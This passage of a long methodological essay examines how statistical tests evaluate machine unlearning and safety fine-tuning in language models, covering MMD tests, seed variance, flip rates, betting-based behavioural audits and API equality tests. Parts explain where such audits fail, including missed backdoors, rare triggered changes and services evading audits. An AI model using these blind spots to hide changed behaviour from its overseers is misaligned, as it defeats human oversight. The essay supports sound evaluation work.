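Three of the statistics also rejected both kinds of retrained model in every run. Those models do differ, because batch size and training time affect the result, but the difference is unrelated to the ten images. A rejection therefore doesn't show that a model has retained information about them.

Allowing for a small difference didn't solve this problem. At ε = 0.1, the test rejected models retrained with larger batches four times out of ten and pruned models once out of ten. Someone who ranked the models by this test would trust the pruned ones more, even though only the pruned models had trained on the images.

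The tests gave the right result under the definition, which requires a match with one particular training procedure. But an unlearned model always has a different history from a retrained one, because it trained on all the data and then went through an extra step. A sensitive enough test will usually detect some effect of that difference. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton suggest a better null hypothesis, that the unlearned models match those produced by some valid way of retraining. Nobody has yet found a practical test of it.

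### The three-sample test

Their own solution is to ask whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. The test measures both distances with MMD:

statistic = (squared distance to retrained − squared distance to original) / standard error

A large positive value means the unlearned models are closer to the original ones, and the tester rejects the null hypothesis. The test rejected the null hypothesis in all ten runs for fine-tuning, pruning and SSD, and in none for random labelling or either kind of retrained model.

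This is an improvement because the test no longer raises a false alarm over batch size, and its rejections show that three methods left models closer to the original model than to the retrained one. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton used simplified versions of the methods, so the results don't show how carefully tuned versions would perform.

The passes are weaker evidence. The null hypothesis is that unlearning was effective, so a method passes if the test fails to show otherwise. Ribero writes that only random labelling "passed the evaluation" and that the test identified the retrained models as "safe". The retrained models are safe, but we know this from how the researchers trained them. For random labelling, the test found no sign that the unlearned models were closer to the original ones, but the two-sample tests showed that they still differed from the retrained ones.

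Noise makes this test easier to pass, because a non-significant result counts as a pass. Suppose the unlearned models' squared distance is 0.06 to the retrained models and 0.05 to the original ones, and the standard error of the difference is 0.01. The unlearned models appear closer to the original ones, but the statistic is only 1 (p = 0.16), so the method passes. With ten times as many models and the same distances, the statistic would be about 3.2 and the method would fail.

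Reversing the null hypothesis would fix this. The tester would assume that the unlearned models are at least as close to the original models as to the retrained ones, and a method would pass only if the data showed otherwise. The reversed test requires no new data, because its p-value is 1 minus that of the first test. The published results give only rejection rates, so readers can't tell whether random labelling would have passed the reversed test.

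Even a reversed test would show only whether the unlearned models are closer to the retrained models or to the original ones. A method that badly damages a model could leave it far from both but slightly closer to the retrained models. The test can't rule this out because it sets no margin for how far the unlearned models may be from the retrained ones. Its formula also assumes that the unlearned models differ from both the original and the retrained models, so strictly speaking it doesn't cover perfect unlearning, where the unlearned and retrained models would not differ.

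### Results from a single trained model

Few researchers can train 5,000 copies of a model, so many start from one trained model, run an unlearning method on it three to ten times with different random seeds, and average the results. *On the Importance of Multiple Training Seeds for Evaluating Machine Unlearning* (Lanyon, Finke and colleagues, 2025) argues that this usually repeats the wrong step, because much of the variation comes from the original training.

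They trained 75 image classifiers for each dataset, identical except for the training seed, and ran the unlearning methods ten times on each. If a tester trains *T* models and runs unlearning *U* times on each, then:

variance of the average = (training variance + unlearning variance / *U*) / *T*

More unlearning runs reduce only the second term. For UNSIR, one of the methods, accuracy on the forgotten class had an average training variance of about 39 and an unlearning variance of about 23, in squared percentage points. Ten unlearning runs can therefore give very different precision:

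| Design | Standard error of average accuracy |
|---|---|
| One trained model, ten unlearning runs | 6.4 points |
| One trained model, unlimited unlearning runs | 6.2 points |
| Ten trained models, one unlearning run each | 2.5 points |

A tester who uses the first design won't notice the problem, because the ten results vary only with the unlearning seed and give a standard error of about 1.5 points instead of 6.4. In an equivalence test with a 5-point margin, the 90% interval would extend 2.5 points on each side when it should extend more than 10, so the method could pass without good evidence.

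Deterministic methods are the extreme case. They give the same result every time they run on the same model, so repeating them makes them look perfectly reliable. For a deterministic version of SSD, accuracy on the forgotten class varied between trained models with a standard deviation of about 21 points. (Lanyon and colleagues had corrected an error in SSD's code without retuning its settings, which may have made it less stable.)

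The number of trained models a tester needs depends on the unlearning method. Lanyon and colleagues calculate that estimating accuracy on the forgotten class to within 1 point either way would take, on average, 184 models for UNSIR, 12 for a method called Bad Teacher and one for random labelling. Random labelling was less stable when the task was to forget part of a class, and most of that variation came from the unlearning seeds. A tester therefore needs a pilot study to find out which step to repeat.

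The problem also affects language models. Lanyon and colleagues ran TOFU's smallest task on a 1-billion-parameter model with five training seeds. For some methods, including gradient ascent, changing the seed moved forget quality across nearly the whole range from failure to success. Each model took about ten minutes to train, so training time is a weak reason for using only one seed.

Most papers claim that a method works, and a company that chooses a method because of such a paper will use it on a different model, so other training seeds matter. Other seeds would be irrelevant to a claim about one model alone, such as a deployed model from which a company has to delete someone's data.

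### When the models can't match

Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, give a reason to expect an unlearned model to differ from a retrained one, even before anyone runs a test. They call an unlearned model "retrain equivalent" if its predictions are, on average, within a set distance of a retrained model's. They show that local unlearning methods, which use only gradients from the forget set, can't guarantee this for models trained in stages.

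Language models do train in stages. A developer might teach a model to follow instructions, then mathematics, then safety, and the order affects the model that results. Yu and colleagues' argument has three steps:

1. Two models train on the same datasets in different orders, so they end up with different parameters.
2. The same local method then runs on both. In the linear models they analyse, each step of gradient ascent multiplies part of the difference between the two by a factor greater than 1. If the factor is 1.01, that part is 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.
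3. Once the two models' predictions are far enough apart, they can't both be close to the same retrained model, so the method has failed for at least one of them.

The proof covers only linear models, so Yu and colleagues also ran experiments on Llama and Qwen language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned four copies of each model on the same four datasets, changing only the safety data's place in the order, and then made each copy unlearn the safety data. The four training histories are identical if the safety stage is left out, so the same standard for successful unlearning applies to all four copies.

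The copies diverged within a few steps. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, gradient ascent reduced the average log-probability of a refusal by 14.9 when the safety data came first, but by only 2.9 when they came last. In two of the larger models, the effect of unlearning on mathematics accuracy varied by more than 20 percentage points depending on the order of the data. The researchers didn't measure how far any copy was from a retrained model.

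Their theorem doesn't cover methods that also use the retain set, change the original training to prepare for later deletions, or come with certified guarantees based on stronger access to the data or model. It also allows a local method to succeed on a particular model, but the method can't guarantee success without knowing how the model was trained. The theorem is therefore narrower than Ribero's statement that a model can never perfectly forget data "just by tweaking its current settings".

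For local methods, the null hypothesis of no difference is probably false, so a non-significant result is more likely to mean that the test was too weak to detect the difference than that the models match.

### When doing nothing passes

When the forget set is small, the original model is often already very close to the retrained one, because one record among thousands has little effect on most predictions. Polat and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts the formation energy of crystals from a database of 44,344 structures. For each of 200 records, they deleted the record, retrained the model exactly, and compared the retrained model with the original and with the models produced by several unlearning methods.

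| Method | Error on deleted record, relative to retraining | Test error, relative to original model |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Fine-tuning on the other records | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Random relabelling | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| NegGrad+ | 1.65 | 1.01 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.08 | 1.08 |

The original model's typical error on a deleted record was within 7% of the retrained model's. Fine-tuning and random relabelling came equally close, so their results are no evidence that they had any effect. Gradient ascent had a large effect, but it made the model much worse on the deleted record than a model never trained on it. NegGrad+, which combines gradient ascent with training on the other records, also raised the error too far, but by less.

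A study of unlearning should include the original model as a positive control. If a test can't distinguish the original model from a retrained one, its failure to distinguish an unlearned model from a retrained one is not evidence that unlearning worked. TOFU's test clearly separated the original models from the retrained ones, so it passes this check.

Several of the gentler methods in the materials study had overlapping confidence intervals, but Polat and colleagues warn that overlap alone "establishes neither statistical equivalence nor the absence of paired differences". For example, two methods with scores of 10 ± 2 and 13 ± 2 have overlapping 95% intervals, but if the scores are independent, the 95% interval for their difference is 3 ± 2.8, which excludes zero.

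When both methods run on the same records, overlap between their intervals is even less informative. Errors vary widely from record to record, so each interval is wide. If one method's error is 1% higher on every record, the intervals will overlap almost completely, even though the difference is consistent. A paired equivalence test avoids this problem.

### Why closeness is harder to show than difference

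A developer could try to show that the two models' whole output distributions are close, and not only that a test found no difference. Computer scientists call this tolerant testing, because the test has to allow for small differences. *The Price of Tolerance in Distribution Testing* (Canonne, Jain and colleagues, 2021) gives the number of samples this requires.

The distance between two unknown distributions over *n* possible outcomes is the sum of the gaps in probability over all the outcomes. An ordinary test has to distinguish identical distributions from ones that are at least a certain distance apart. For a fixed distance and a large *n*, the number of samples it needs grows like *n*^(2/3). A tolerant test has to distinguish a small distance from a larger one. If the small distance is half the larger one, the number of samples grows like *n* / log *n*, almost as fast as *n* itself.

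| Possible outcomes (*n*) | Identical or far apart: *n*^(2/3) | Close or far apart: *n* / log *n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 460 | 1,100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 72,000 |
| 10 billion | 4.6 million | 430 million |

(These figures leave out constant factors, so they show how the requirements grow and not how many samples a real test needs.)

An ordinary test can treat any consistent mismatch between two distributions as evidence that they differ, because identical distributions have none. A tolerant test has to estimate the total size of the mismatches. Millions of mismatches, each too small to detect, could add up to a large distance, so the tester needs enough samples to cover most of the outcomes. *Exploring the Gap between Tolerant and Non-tolerant Distribution Testing* (2021) notes that tolerant tests of most natural properties of distributions need almost as many samples as there are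 outcomes.

Language models are hard to compare because they have a vast number of possible outputs. A ten-word answer with ten plausible words at each position has 10 billion versions. Continuous quantities, such as the probabilities that a model gives to its answers, are even harder to compare. According to *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Closeness Testing for Continuous Distributions* (2025), no test with a finite number of samples can reliably tell whether two arbitrary continuous distributions are the same or far apart. Tests such as MMD can still work well in practice, but any guarantee about their power depends on assumptions, such as that the distributions are smooth.

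Particle physicists also need to allow for harmless differences, because they compare their data with simulations that they know are slightly wrong. A sensitive test would therefore reject even a correct theory. In *Testing Imprecise Hypotheses*, Kania, Manole and colleagues (2025) study tests that reject only if the data are too far from every distribution near the prediction. A very small tolerance barely reduces the test's power, but larger ones reduce it more, until testing becomes as hard as estimating the distance itself. Such a test could allow for the effect of batch size on a retrained model, but a pass would still mean only that the test failed to find a difference.

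These results describe the worst case, and some comparisons are much easier. Canonne and colleagues show that when the tester knows one of the distributions exactly, the number of samples needed depends on how many outcomes are reasonably likely under that distribution. A tester could compare the whole distributions of two models' answers to a single four-option multiple-choice question with a modest number of samples, but nobody could collect enough samples to do the same for open-ended text.

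A claim that an unlearned model matches a retrained one should therefore name a score. For instance, a developer might claim that unlearned models give the forgotten answers at a rate within 2 percentage points of retrained models, averaged over a stated set of questions and a stated number of training seeds. The sample size needed to test that claim depends on the margin and how much the score varies, not on how many different texts the models could write. The claim is also narrower than a claim that the models' output distributions are close, which would guarantee close results on every bounded score. Models can match on one score and differ on others, as *Nullify*'s results on TOFU showed.

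## Comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning

Safety fine-tuning is easier to check than unlearning in one respect, because the standard of comparison is the original model, which already exists. A developer can put the same questions to both models as often as necessary. But "unchanged" is a much broader claim than "forgotten", which concerns only one set of data.

### Three claims that nothing else changed

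*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) presents a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around a model's refusals. The defence trains a model to treat a disguised request like the plain one. One version, ACT, trains the model's internal activations to match for the two requests. The paper concludes that ACT reduced jailbreaks "at no significant cost to benign refusals".

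That conclusion rests on 191 harmless prompts that look harmful. After ACT, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88.3% of them, with a 95% interval from 81.8% to 94.2%. If the training switched the model between answering and refusing on 10% of such prompts, a significance test would fail to detect a fall in answers from 88% to 85% about three times in four. That fall would raise refusals of harmless prompts from 12% to 15%, an increase of a quarter.

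The same prompts did show a larger loss after BCT, a version that trains on written answers instead of activations. The model answered only 75.5% of them, which the paper reports as a substantial decrease. BCT therefore serves as a positive control showing that the prompts can detect a loss of roughly 13 points, but it doesn't show that they can detect a loss of 3 points.

The paper's MMLU results are more precise, with intervals of about 1 point either way. When the researchers used ACT to stop their smallest model from agreeing with users' wrong answers, its MMLU score fell from 61.0% to 58.6%. A fall of that size on the 191 prompts would reach significance less than one time in five.

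Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model to give fewer unsafe answers "while maintaining reasoning ability". Their evidence on reasoning is a set of 200 mathematics problems, of which the original model solved 186 (93.0%) and the fine-tuned model solved 185 (92.5%). They report these scores without an interval.

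The 95% interval depends on how many answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the new model failed six problems that the old model solved, and solved five that the old model failed, the interval runs from a 3.8-point fall to a 2.8-point gain. In the worst case, those counts are 15 and 14, and the interval runs from a 5.8-point fall to a 4.8-point gain. The result is therefore good evidence against a collapse in mathematical ability but weak evidence against a loss of 2 or 3 points.

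Latif and colleagues tested safety more thoroughly. They collected eight answers to each of 200 harmful prompts and reported that unsafe answers fell by 5.5 points, with an interval of 3.5 to 7.6. They acknowledge that they used one training seed and one mathematics benchmark, and that they still need a proper test of whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

The third claim comes from Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*. LoRA leaves a model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used it to teach three reasoning models to refuse harmful requests, and concluded that this largely avoids the safety tax. They tested the models on mathematics, science and programming, and plotted the scores without stating intervals.

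The mathematics test was the 2024 AIME, a competition with 30 problems, and each model attempted every problem eight times. A model that solves a problem half the time will usually get between two and six of its eight attempts right. If the variance of a single attempt averages 0.1 across the problems, this random variation alone gives a 95% interval of nearly 6 percentage points either way for the difference between two models.

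| Claim | Test | Fall that the test would detect 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| ACT doesn't increase refusals of harmless prompts | 191 prompts | About 6 points, if 10% of answers change |
| Latif and colleagues' fine-tune maintains reasoning | 200 problems | About 5 points, if 5.5% of answers change |
| LoRA preserves mathematics | 30 problems, eight attempts each | About 8 points |

Xue and Mirzasoleiman have other evidence for their claim. Ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model clearly lowered scores on the same benchmarks, and LoRA did better across three models and several subjects. These results support the claim that LoRA lowers scores less than full fine-tuning does, but they give weaker support to the claim that LoRA doesn't lower scores at all. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report slight drops in some cases, and LoRA did not give a good balance between safety and usefulness on a model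 trained to follow instructions rather than to reason.

Some researchers state how large a loss would matter. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) flags a fine-tuned model if its capability score falls more than 5 points below the base model's, and reports intervals. But the flag depends on the observed fall, so a model with a true fall of exactly 5 points would go unflagged about half the time. An equivalence test would require the whole confidence interval for the change to lie within 5 points of zero.

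### Equal scores, different answers

Even a precise estimate of average accuracy can miss a great deal of change. Suppose that two models answer the same 1,000 questions:

| | Right after fine-tuning | Wrong after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 620 | 80 |
| Wrong before | 80 | 220 |

Both models score 70%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference is ±2.1 points, so they pass an equivalence test with a margin of 3 points. Yet 16% of the answers changed between right and wrong. Of the 700 questions that the original model got right, the fine-tuned model gets 80 (11%) wrong. If most of those 80 are about medicine, the fine-tuned model is worse for someone who asks it medical questions, even though its average score is the same.

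In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with the originals. Even when accuracy was similar, many answers had changed from correct to incorrect or from incorrect to correct. They called these changes "flips" and proposed reporting the percentage of flips alongside accuracy. The compressed models were also significantly worse at writing free-form answers.

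Two years later, Singh counted flips in 1,707 published comparisons of compressed and original models. The median comparison had flips on 12% of questions and a net change in accuracy of 2.2 points. In 145 comparisons the two models had the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 went from wrong to right.

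Newer compression methods changed fewer answers than older ones, with a median of 4.8% flipped instead of 13.7%. The net change in accuracy shrank in proportion, so in both groups flips were about five times as common as that change would suggest. Singh also found that most comparisons were inconclusive, with 69% of those for older methods and 78% of those for newer methods showing neither a significant difference nor equivalence to within 2 points.

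These figures are for compression, which is meant to preserve behaviour, so flip rates after safety fine-tuning could be quite different. Averages can hide changes there too. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports 482 training runs in which the average MMLU score went from 38.51% after the first pass through the data to 38.54% after the last. Average compliance with harmful requests did not change. Yet the training changed the rate of misaligned behaviour in every type of deliberately flawed model tested.

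The choice of baseline may partly explain this. The paper suggests that training had most of its effect early on, and scores taken only after the first pass can't reveal a change that happened during it.

### Flips without any change to the model

Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, object that some answers flip even when nobody has altered the model. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Occasionally that is enough to change a word, and the rest of the answer follows from it. The researchers, who work at Amazon, gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model about 25,000 questions under various conditions:

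| Condition | Answers flipped | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same command, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 points |
| Different hardware | 2.7% | +0.14 points |
| 8-bit parameters and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 points |
| 8-bit attention calculations | 9.0% | −0.79 points |

The last two rows have almost the same flip rate, but only the last shows a significant loss of accuracy. Kübler and colleagues conclude that the flip rate is a poor way to detect harm. They add that it has no natural null hypothesis, since the expected flip rate isn't zero even for identical models.

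Kübler and colleagues test the direction of the flips, the answers that change between correct and incorrect. If two models are equally accurate, each flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. An even split of 80 losses and 80 gains gives no evidence of harm, while 95 losses and 65 gains give a one-sided p-value of about 0.01. On a larger Llama model, the test detected a loss of only 0.3 points. It is still a test for a difference, though, and the researchers warn that a model that barely passes may be slightly worse.

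For the model with 8-bit parameters, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy lies within 0.4 points of zero, which is excellent evidence that overall accuracy barely changed. But answers flipped at least three times as often as in any of the reruns, so the interval doesn't show that the answers are unchanged. It supports the claim that "accuracy is unchanged", but a developer who says "the model behaves as before" also has to explain the extra flips.

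Some developers now run the original model more than once and compare its answers to get a baseline flip rate. *Shallow Encoding Emits Deep Memories* (2026) reports that its compressed models flip answers about as often as a second sample from the original does. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) gives intervals for its flip rates and reruns the uncompressed model under different conditions to measure the background rate. A claim that two flip rates are about the same still needs a margin, as does a claim that two models are about equally accurate.

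Reruns can also change conclusions about safety. Latif and colleagues compared the same fine-tuned model with the original twice, using the same recorded settings. The fine-tuned model's rate of unsafe answers was 3.0 points higher than the original's in one comparison and 5.5 points lower in the other. For this reason, they based their main results on eight answers per prompt.

### An audit that bets on a difference

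Besides checking whether a model's answers are correct, a developer may want to know whether it has become ruder, more evasive or more willing to help with crime. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test for any behaviour that a tester can score from 0 to 1. The main experiments use an automatic classifier to score toxicity.

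The test works like a series of bets that the two models differ:

1. The tester starts with an imaginary stake of 1.
2. Both models answer a new batch of prompts, and the classifier scores every answer.
3. A small neural network, trained only on earlier batches, turns each score into a number. Its training rewards it for giving the original model's scores higher numbers than the new model's.
4. For each prompt, the tester multiplies the stake by a factor that depends on the gap between the two numbers.
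5. If the stake reaches 20, the tester concludes that the behaviour has changed. Otherwise, the network trains on the latest batch and the test continues.

The factor for each prompt is:

factor = (1 + number for original − number for new model) / e^ε

Here ε is the tolerance, the amount of change the tester will accept. At ε = 0, numbers of 0.20 and 0.05 give a factor of 1.15. If the stake starts at 1 and grows by 5% per prompt, it reaches 20 after 62 prompts.

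If the models behave identically, the network has no difference to learn and the bets are fair. A gambler who starts a fair game with 1 dollar has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars, so a test that reports a difference at 20 dollars has a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. This limit holds no matter how often the tester checks the results. With an ordinary test, checking repeatedly and stopping at the first significant result raises the false-alarm rate.

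The same reasoning works when the test allows a tolerance, ε. Richter and colleagues define the distance between two models as the largest average gap that any network of the chosen type could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average factor is at most (1 + ε) / e^ε. This is never more than 1, so the bets don't favour the tester.

#### What the audit detected

In the first experiment, Richter and colleagues fine-tuned away the safety training of three small chat models, saving ten versions of each along the way. With ε = 0 and up to 2,000 prompts, the test detected almost 80% of changes even for the versions closest to the original Llama model. It needed fewer prompts for versions that had changed more. When they compared a model with itself using different random seeds, the false alarm rate stayed below 5%.

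These are good results for a detector, but the test still missed the smallest change in the experiment, the partial removal of a model's safety training, about one time in five. By the formula in the first section, a pass therefore favours "no change" over a change of that size by nearly five to one.

The second experiment used tolerances above zero. Richter and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on five sets of unrelated tasks, such as translation and classification, and all five raised its toxicity. One model ended up more toxic than a version deliberately trained to refuse less. The smallest tolerance, 0.0038, was the distance between the original model and the same model with different sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five every time. At larger tolerances it detected fewer, as it should.

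#### Why a pass is not a certificate

The null hypothesis is that the change is within the tolerance, so a tester who stops at a stake of 12 hasn't shown that it is. Richter and colleagues prove that their test eventually detects any change beyond the tolerance if the network learns well enough, but their guarantee doesn't limit how many prompts this takes.

Reversing the null is harder here than for exam accuracy. To show that the distance is less than ε, the tester has to rule out every network of that type that could separate the scores well enough, including those that training never found. A single such network is enough to show that the distance is more than ε.

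A tester could settle for a simpler measure of distance, such as *D* from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which here is the largest difference between the two models in the share of answers below any toxicity cut-off. With 4,000 independent scores from each model, a standard inequality implies with 95% confidence that the true *D* is at most 4.7 percentage points above the observed one. An observed *D* of 1 point would therefore rule out a true difference of 6 points or more at any cut-off. Reducing the margin to 1 point would require about 88,000 scores per model.

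### When a classifier finds no distance

The distance in the betting test can be smaller than the real difference between two models because two very different answers may have the same toxicity score. The network may also be too simple to use a difference in the scores, or its training may miss the best solution. These weaknesses make a test for change less likely to detect one but never cause a false alarm, whereas they would make a test for sameness certify some models as unchanged when they had changed.

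For example, in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell the outputs of four language models from those of their quantised versions, which store parameters with fewer bits. After training on 10,000 texts per version, the classifiers were right only 49% to 52% of the time on new texts, about the same as guessing. Earlier researchers had reported about 98% accuracy with the same approach when the texts came from entirely different models.

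A classifier accuracy of 50% doesn't prove that quantisation leaves the outputs unchanged. Even the best possible classifier does badly if most texts could have come from either model. If the two output distributions overlap by 96%, its accuracy is 52%. With 2,000 test texts, chance alone moves the score by about 2 points either way, so a score of 50% can't rule out a difference of that size. With a weaker classifier, the true difference could be much larger.

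### Comparing the text of the answers

A test that combines evidence from many outputs can find differences that can't be seen in a single output. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents such a test for customers who want to check that a company is running the model they pay for. The test also suits comparing a model before and after safety fine-tuning, provided that the prompts are harmless. On harmful prompts, it would mostly detect the new refusals, which are the purpose of the fine-tuning.

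Gao and colleagues ran their simulations with 25 prompts, each a 100-character fragment from Wikipedia in one of five languages. Each model continued every fragment about ten times, for up to 50 tokens. The test then applies MMD, the kernel statistic from the previous section, and measures the similarity of two continuations of the same prompt by counting the positions at which they have the same token. For example, "in the city of Leeds" and "in the town of Leeds" match at four positions out of five.

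With 250 continuations from each model, median power was 77.4% against models that were quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their word choices). Power was much lower against the mildest quantisation, which stores numbers in 16 bits instead of 32.

Gao and colleagues' fine-tuning results are the most relevant to claims that a model is unchanged. They trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of either Wikipedia text or computer code. After one pass through the data, which took only 42 small updates, the test detected the change in Wikipedia continuations more than half the time, even for the model trained on code. They suggest that the effects of full fine-tuning are hard to confine to one kind of text. If so, the claim that "nothing else changed" is usually false when taken literally.

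The test also misses some differences entirely, because its distance measure depends only on how often each token appears at each position, not on which tokens appear together. Suppose one model answers "take aspirin" half the time and "avoid alcohol" the other half, while another answers "take alcohol" and "avoid aspirin" equally often. The two models never give the same answer, but the distance between them is zero, so no number of samples would reveal the difference. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate all distributions. Other measures can in principle, but they had less power with samples this small.

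The researchers also tested 31 commercial services that claimed to run Llama models, and 11 differed significantly from the official versions. The test has 77.4% power against a typical distortion, so a service running the official version is about four times as likely to pass as one running a typically distorted version. That ratio is lower for subtler distortions, so the other 20 passes are weaker evidence against those.

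#### Later tests

Cai and colleagues tried the same test a year later and found that its power against smaller quantised models stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, a level at which passing the test is no evidence that a model is unchanged.

They also considered a company that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The squared MMD distance is proportional to the square of the share of requests diverted. If one request in ten goes to the cheaper model, the squared distance is 1% of what it would be if all of them did. The same arithmetic applies to a fine-tuned model that answers in a new way one time in ten and otherwise as before.

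*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a test meant to work even when companies try to recognise and evade such audits. The tester sends prompts that look like ordinary traffic, collects one answer to each, and ranks it against many answers from a local copy of the expected model. If the two models are the same, every rank should be equally likely. Like the earlier tests, this one can detect a substituted model but can't prove that the API is running the expected one.

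### What a sensitive test can rule out

Developers who rely on these tests can reasonably reply that when a test has repeatedly detected a known change, a non-significant result on a new model is evidence against a change of the same kind and size. That evidence can be strong, since with 95% power and a 5% significance level, a non-significant result is 19 times as likely if the model is unchanged as it is if that change occurred.

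This is the power approach from sensory science, except that the tester measures the power by experiment instead of calculating it. For a kernel statistic or a trained network, no simple formula gives the power against realistic changes, so an experiment may be the only way to measure it. A developer gives readers useful information by reporting that the test detected a mild fine-tune in 95 of 100 trials but found no significant difference after the safety fine-tune.

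The conclusion applies only to the kind of change tested in the experiment. Richter and colleagues showed that their test can detect the removal of safety training by its effect on toxicity. A model that has started refusing medical questions might have the same toxicity scores as before, and the test would then find no difference, however many prompts the model answered.

Tests can also miss rare changes. Richter and colleagues say that their test isn't designed to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. Ordinary changes can be just as hard to find if they affect few prompts. If a fine-tune alters the answers to one prompt in 1,000, a random set of 25 prompts has about a 2.5% chance of including an affected prompt, and collecting more answers to the same 25 prompts doesn't improve that chance.

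## What matching outputs leave unshown about a removed capability

A developer who tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model usually checks the result by asking the model about it. An equivalence test can show that the answers are close to those of a model that never learned the material, but the knowledge may remain, because a model can hold information that doesn't appear in its answers to a particular set of questions.

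### Prompts, scoring and ways of asking

Any test of a model's outputs can give a different result if the prompts, the way of asking or the scoring rule changes. For example, *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language doesn't necessarily carry over to others and can reinforce harmful content in them.

*LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) shows how a scoring rule can mislead. In one example, a model was asked which language an author writes in. After gradient ascent, its answer degenerated into lists of words but still contained the key word, "English". The answer's score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 1.00 to 0.20, wrongly suggesting that the model had forgotten it.

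A benchmark can miss answers that users would see, because most benchmarks make the model pick the most probable token at every step, whereas chatbots usually choose among likely tokens at random. If a model gives a supposedly forgotten answer 1% of the time, its most probable answer won't reveal it, but someone who asks 64 times has a 47% chance of seeing it at least once. *Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured the most revealing of *k* answers on three benchmarks. For almost all existing unlearning methods, leakage rose sharply with *k*.

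Some leakage is normal. One test question asks for the new number of a Polish bus route formerly numbered 666. The retrained model gave the right number, 669, in at least one of 64 answers, although the source article was in the forget set. An unlearned model that never gave this answer would match the retrained model less well than one that sometimes did.

Many benchmarks can't take this into account. According to Yoon and colleagues, two popular ones, RWKU and WMDP, have no retrained model to compare with, and some later papers omit the comparison even when they use TOFU. Without it, a lower score always counts as better.

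### Scores at chance level

WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about biological, chemical and computer security hazards. Each question has four choices, so a model that guesses at random should get 25% right, and developers often take a score near that as a sign that the knowledge is gone.

Suppose an unlearned model gets 31 of 100 questions right. Guessing would produce a score at least that high about 10% of the time, so the result is not significantly above chance. But the 95% interval runs from about 23% to 41%. If the model knows some answers and guesses the rest, the formula for discriminators in a taste panel applies here too:

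accuracy = share known + (1 − share known) × 1/4

An accuracy of 41% would mean that the model still knows about 21% of the answers.

To show that little knowledge remains, a developer can set a limit on accuracy and test the null hypothesis that the model's accuracy is at or above that limit. The table gives the number of questions needed for 80% power if the model's true accuracy is 25%.

| Limit on accuracy | Share of answers known at that limit | Questions needed |
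|---|---|---|
| 35% | 13% | 130 |
| 30% | 7% | 500 |
| 27% | 3% | 3,000 |

A score well below chance may also mean the capability remains. Guessing gives 15 or fewer correct answers out of 100 only about 1% of the time, so a model that scores this low is probably avoiding the right answers, which requires some information about them.

Even 25% may be the wrong target for a claim of unlearning. A model that never saw the forget set might rule out implausible choices and score 35%. A successfully unlearned model should then score about 35% too.

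### No successes in *n* attempts

Sometimes the tester never gets the forgotten answer at all. If each attempt would succeed with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound ≈ 3 / *n*

With no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could therefore be as high as 1%.

Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Missing data as data* credits it to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Drug companies use it for side effects that never occurred in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that a side effect's absence from a trial doesn't mean the drug can't cause it.

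*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harms. The same question applies to tests of models. If an automatic judge detects only half of the answers that reveal information the model was meant to forget, the bound doubles to 6/*n*.

The attempts also have to be independent, which repeats of one question are not, just as repeated tastings by one assessor are not. If a model still knows 10% of the facts in the forget set and a tester asks about ten facts picked at random from that set, 100 times each, there is a 35% chance that the model knows none of the ten.

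A small upper bound on the failure rate can still allow many failures when a model has many users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) notes that safety tests typically use hundreds to thousands of prompts, while deployed models receive billions a day. No failures in 1,000 attempts would be compatible with 3 million failures in a billion requests.

Even a rate very close to zero doesn't show that a model lacks the information. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three ordinary language models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who wrote a book, and collected 1,000 answers to each. They also trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states to judge whether an answer was correct. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the right answer in 1,000 attempts, but the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer.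 By the rule of three, each of those right answers has a probability of at most 0.3% when someone asks in that way, yet the model still contains information that distinguishes it from the wrong ones.

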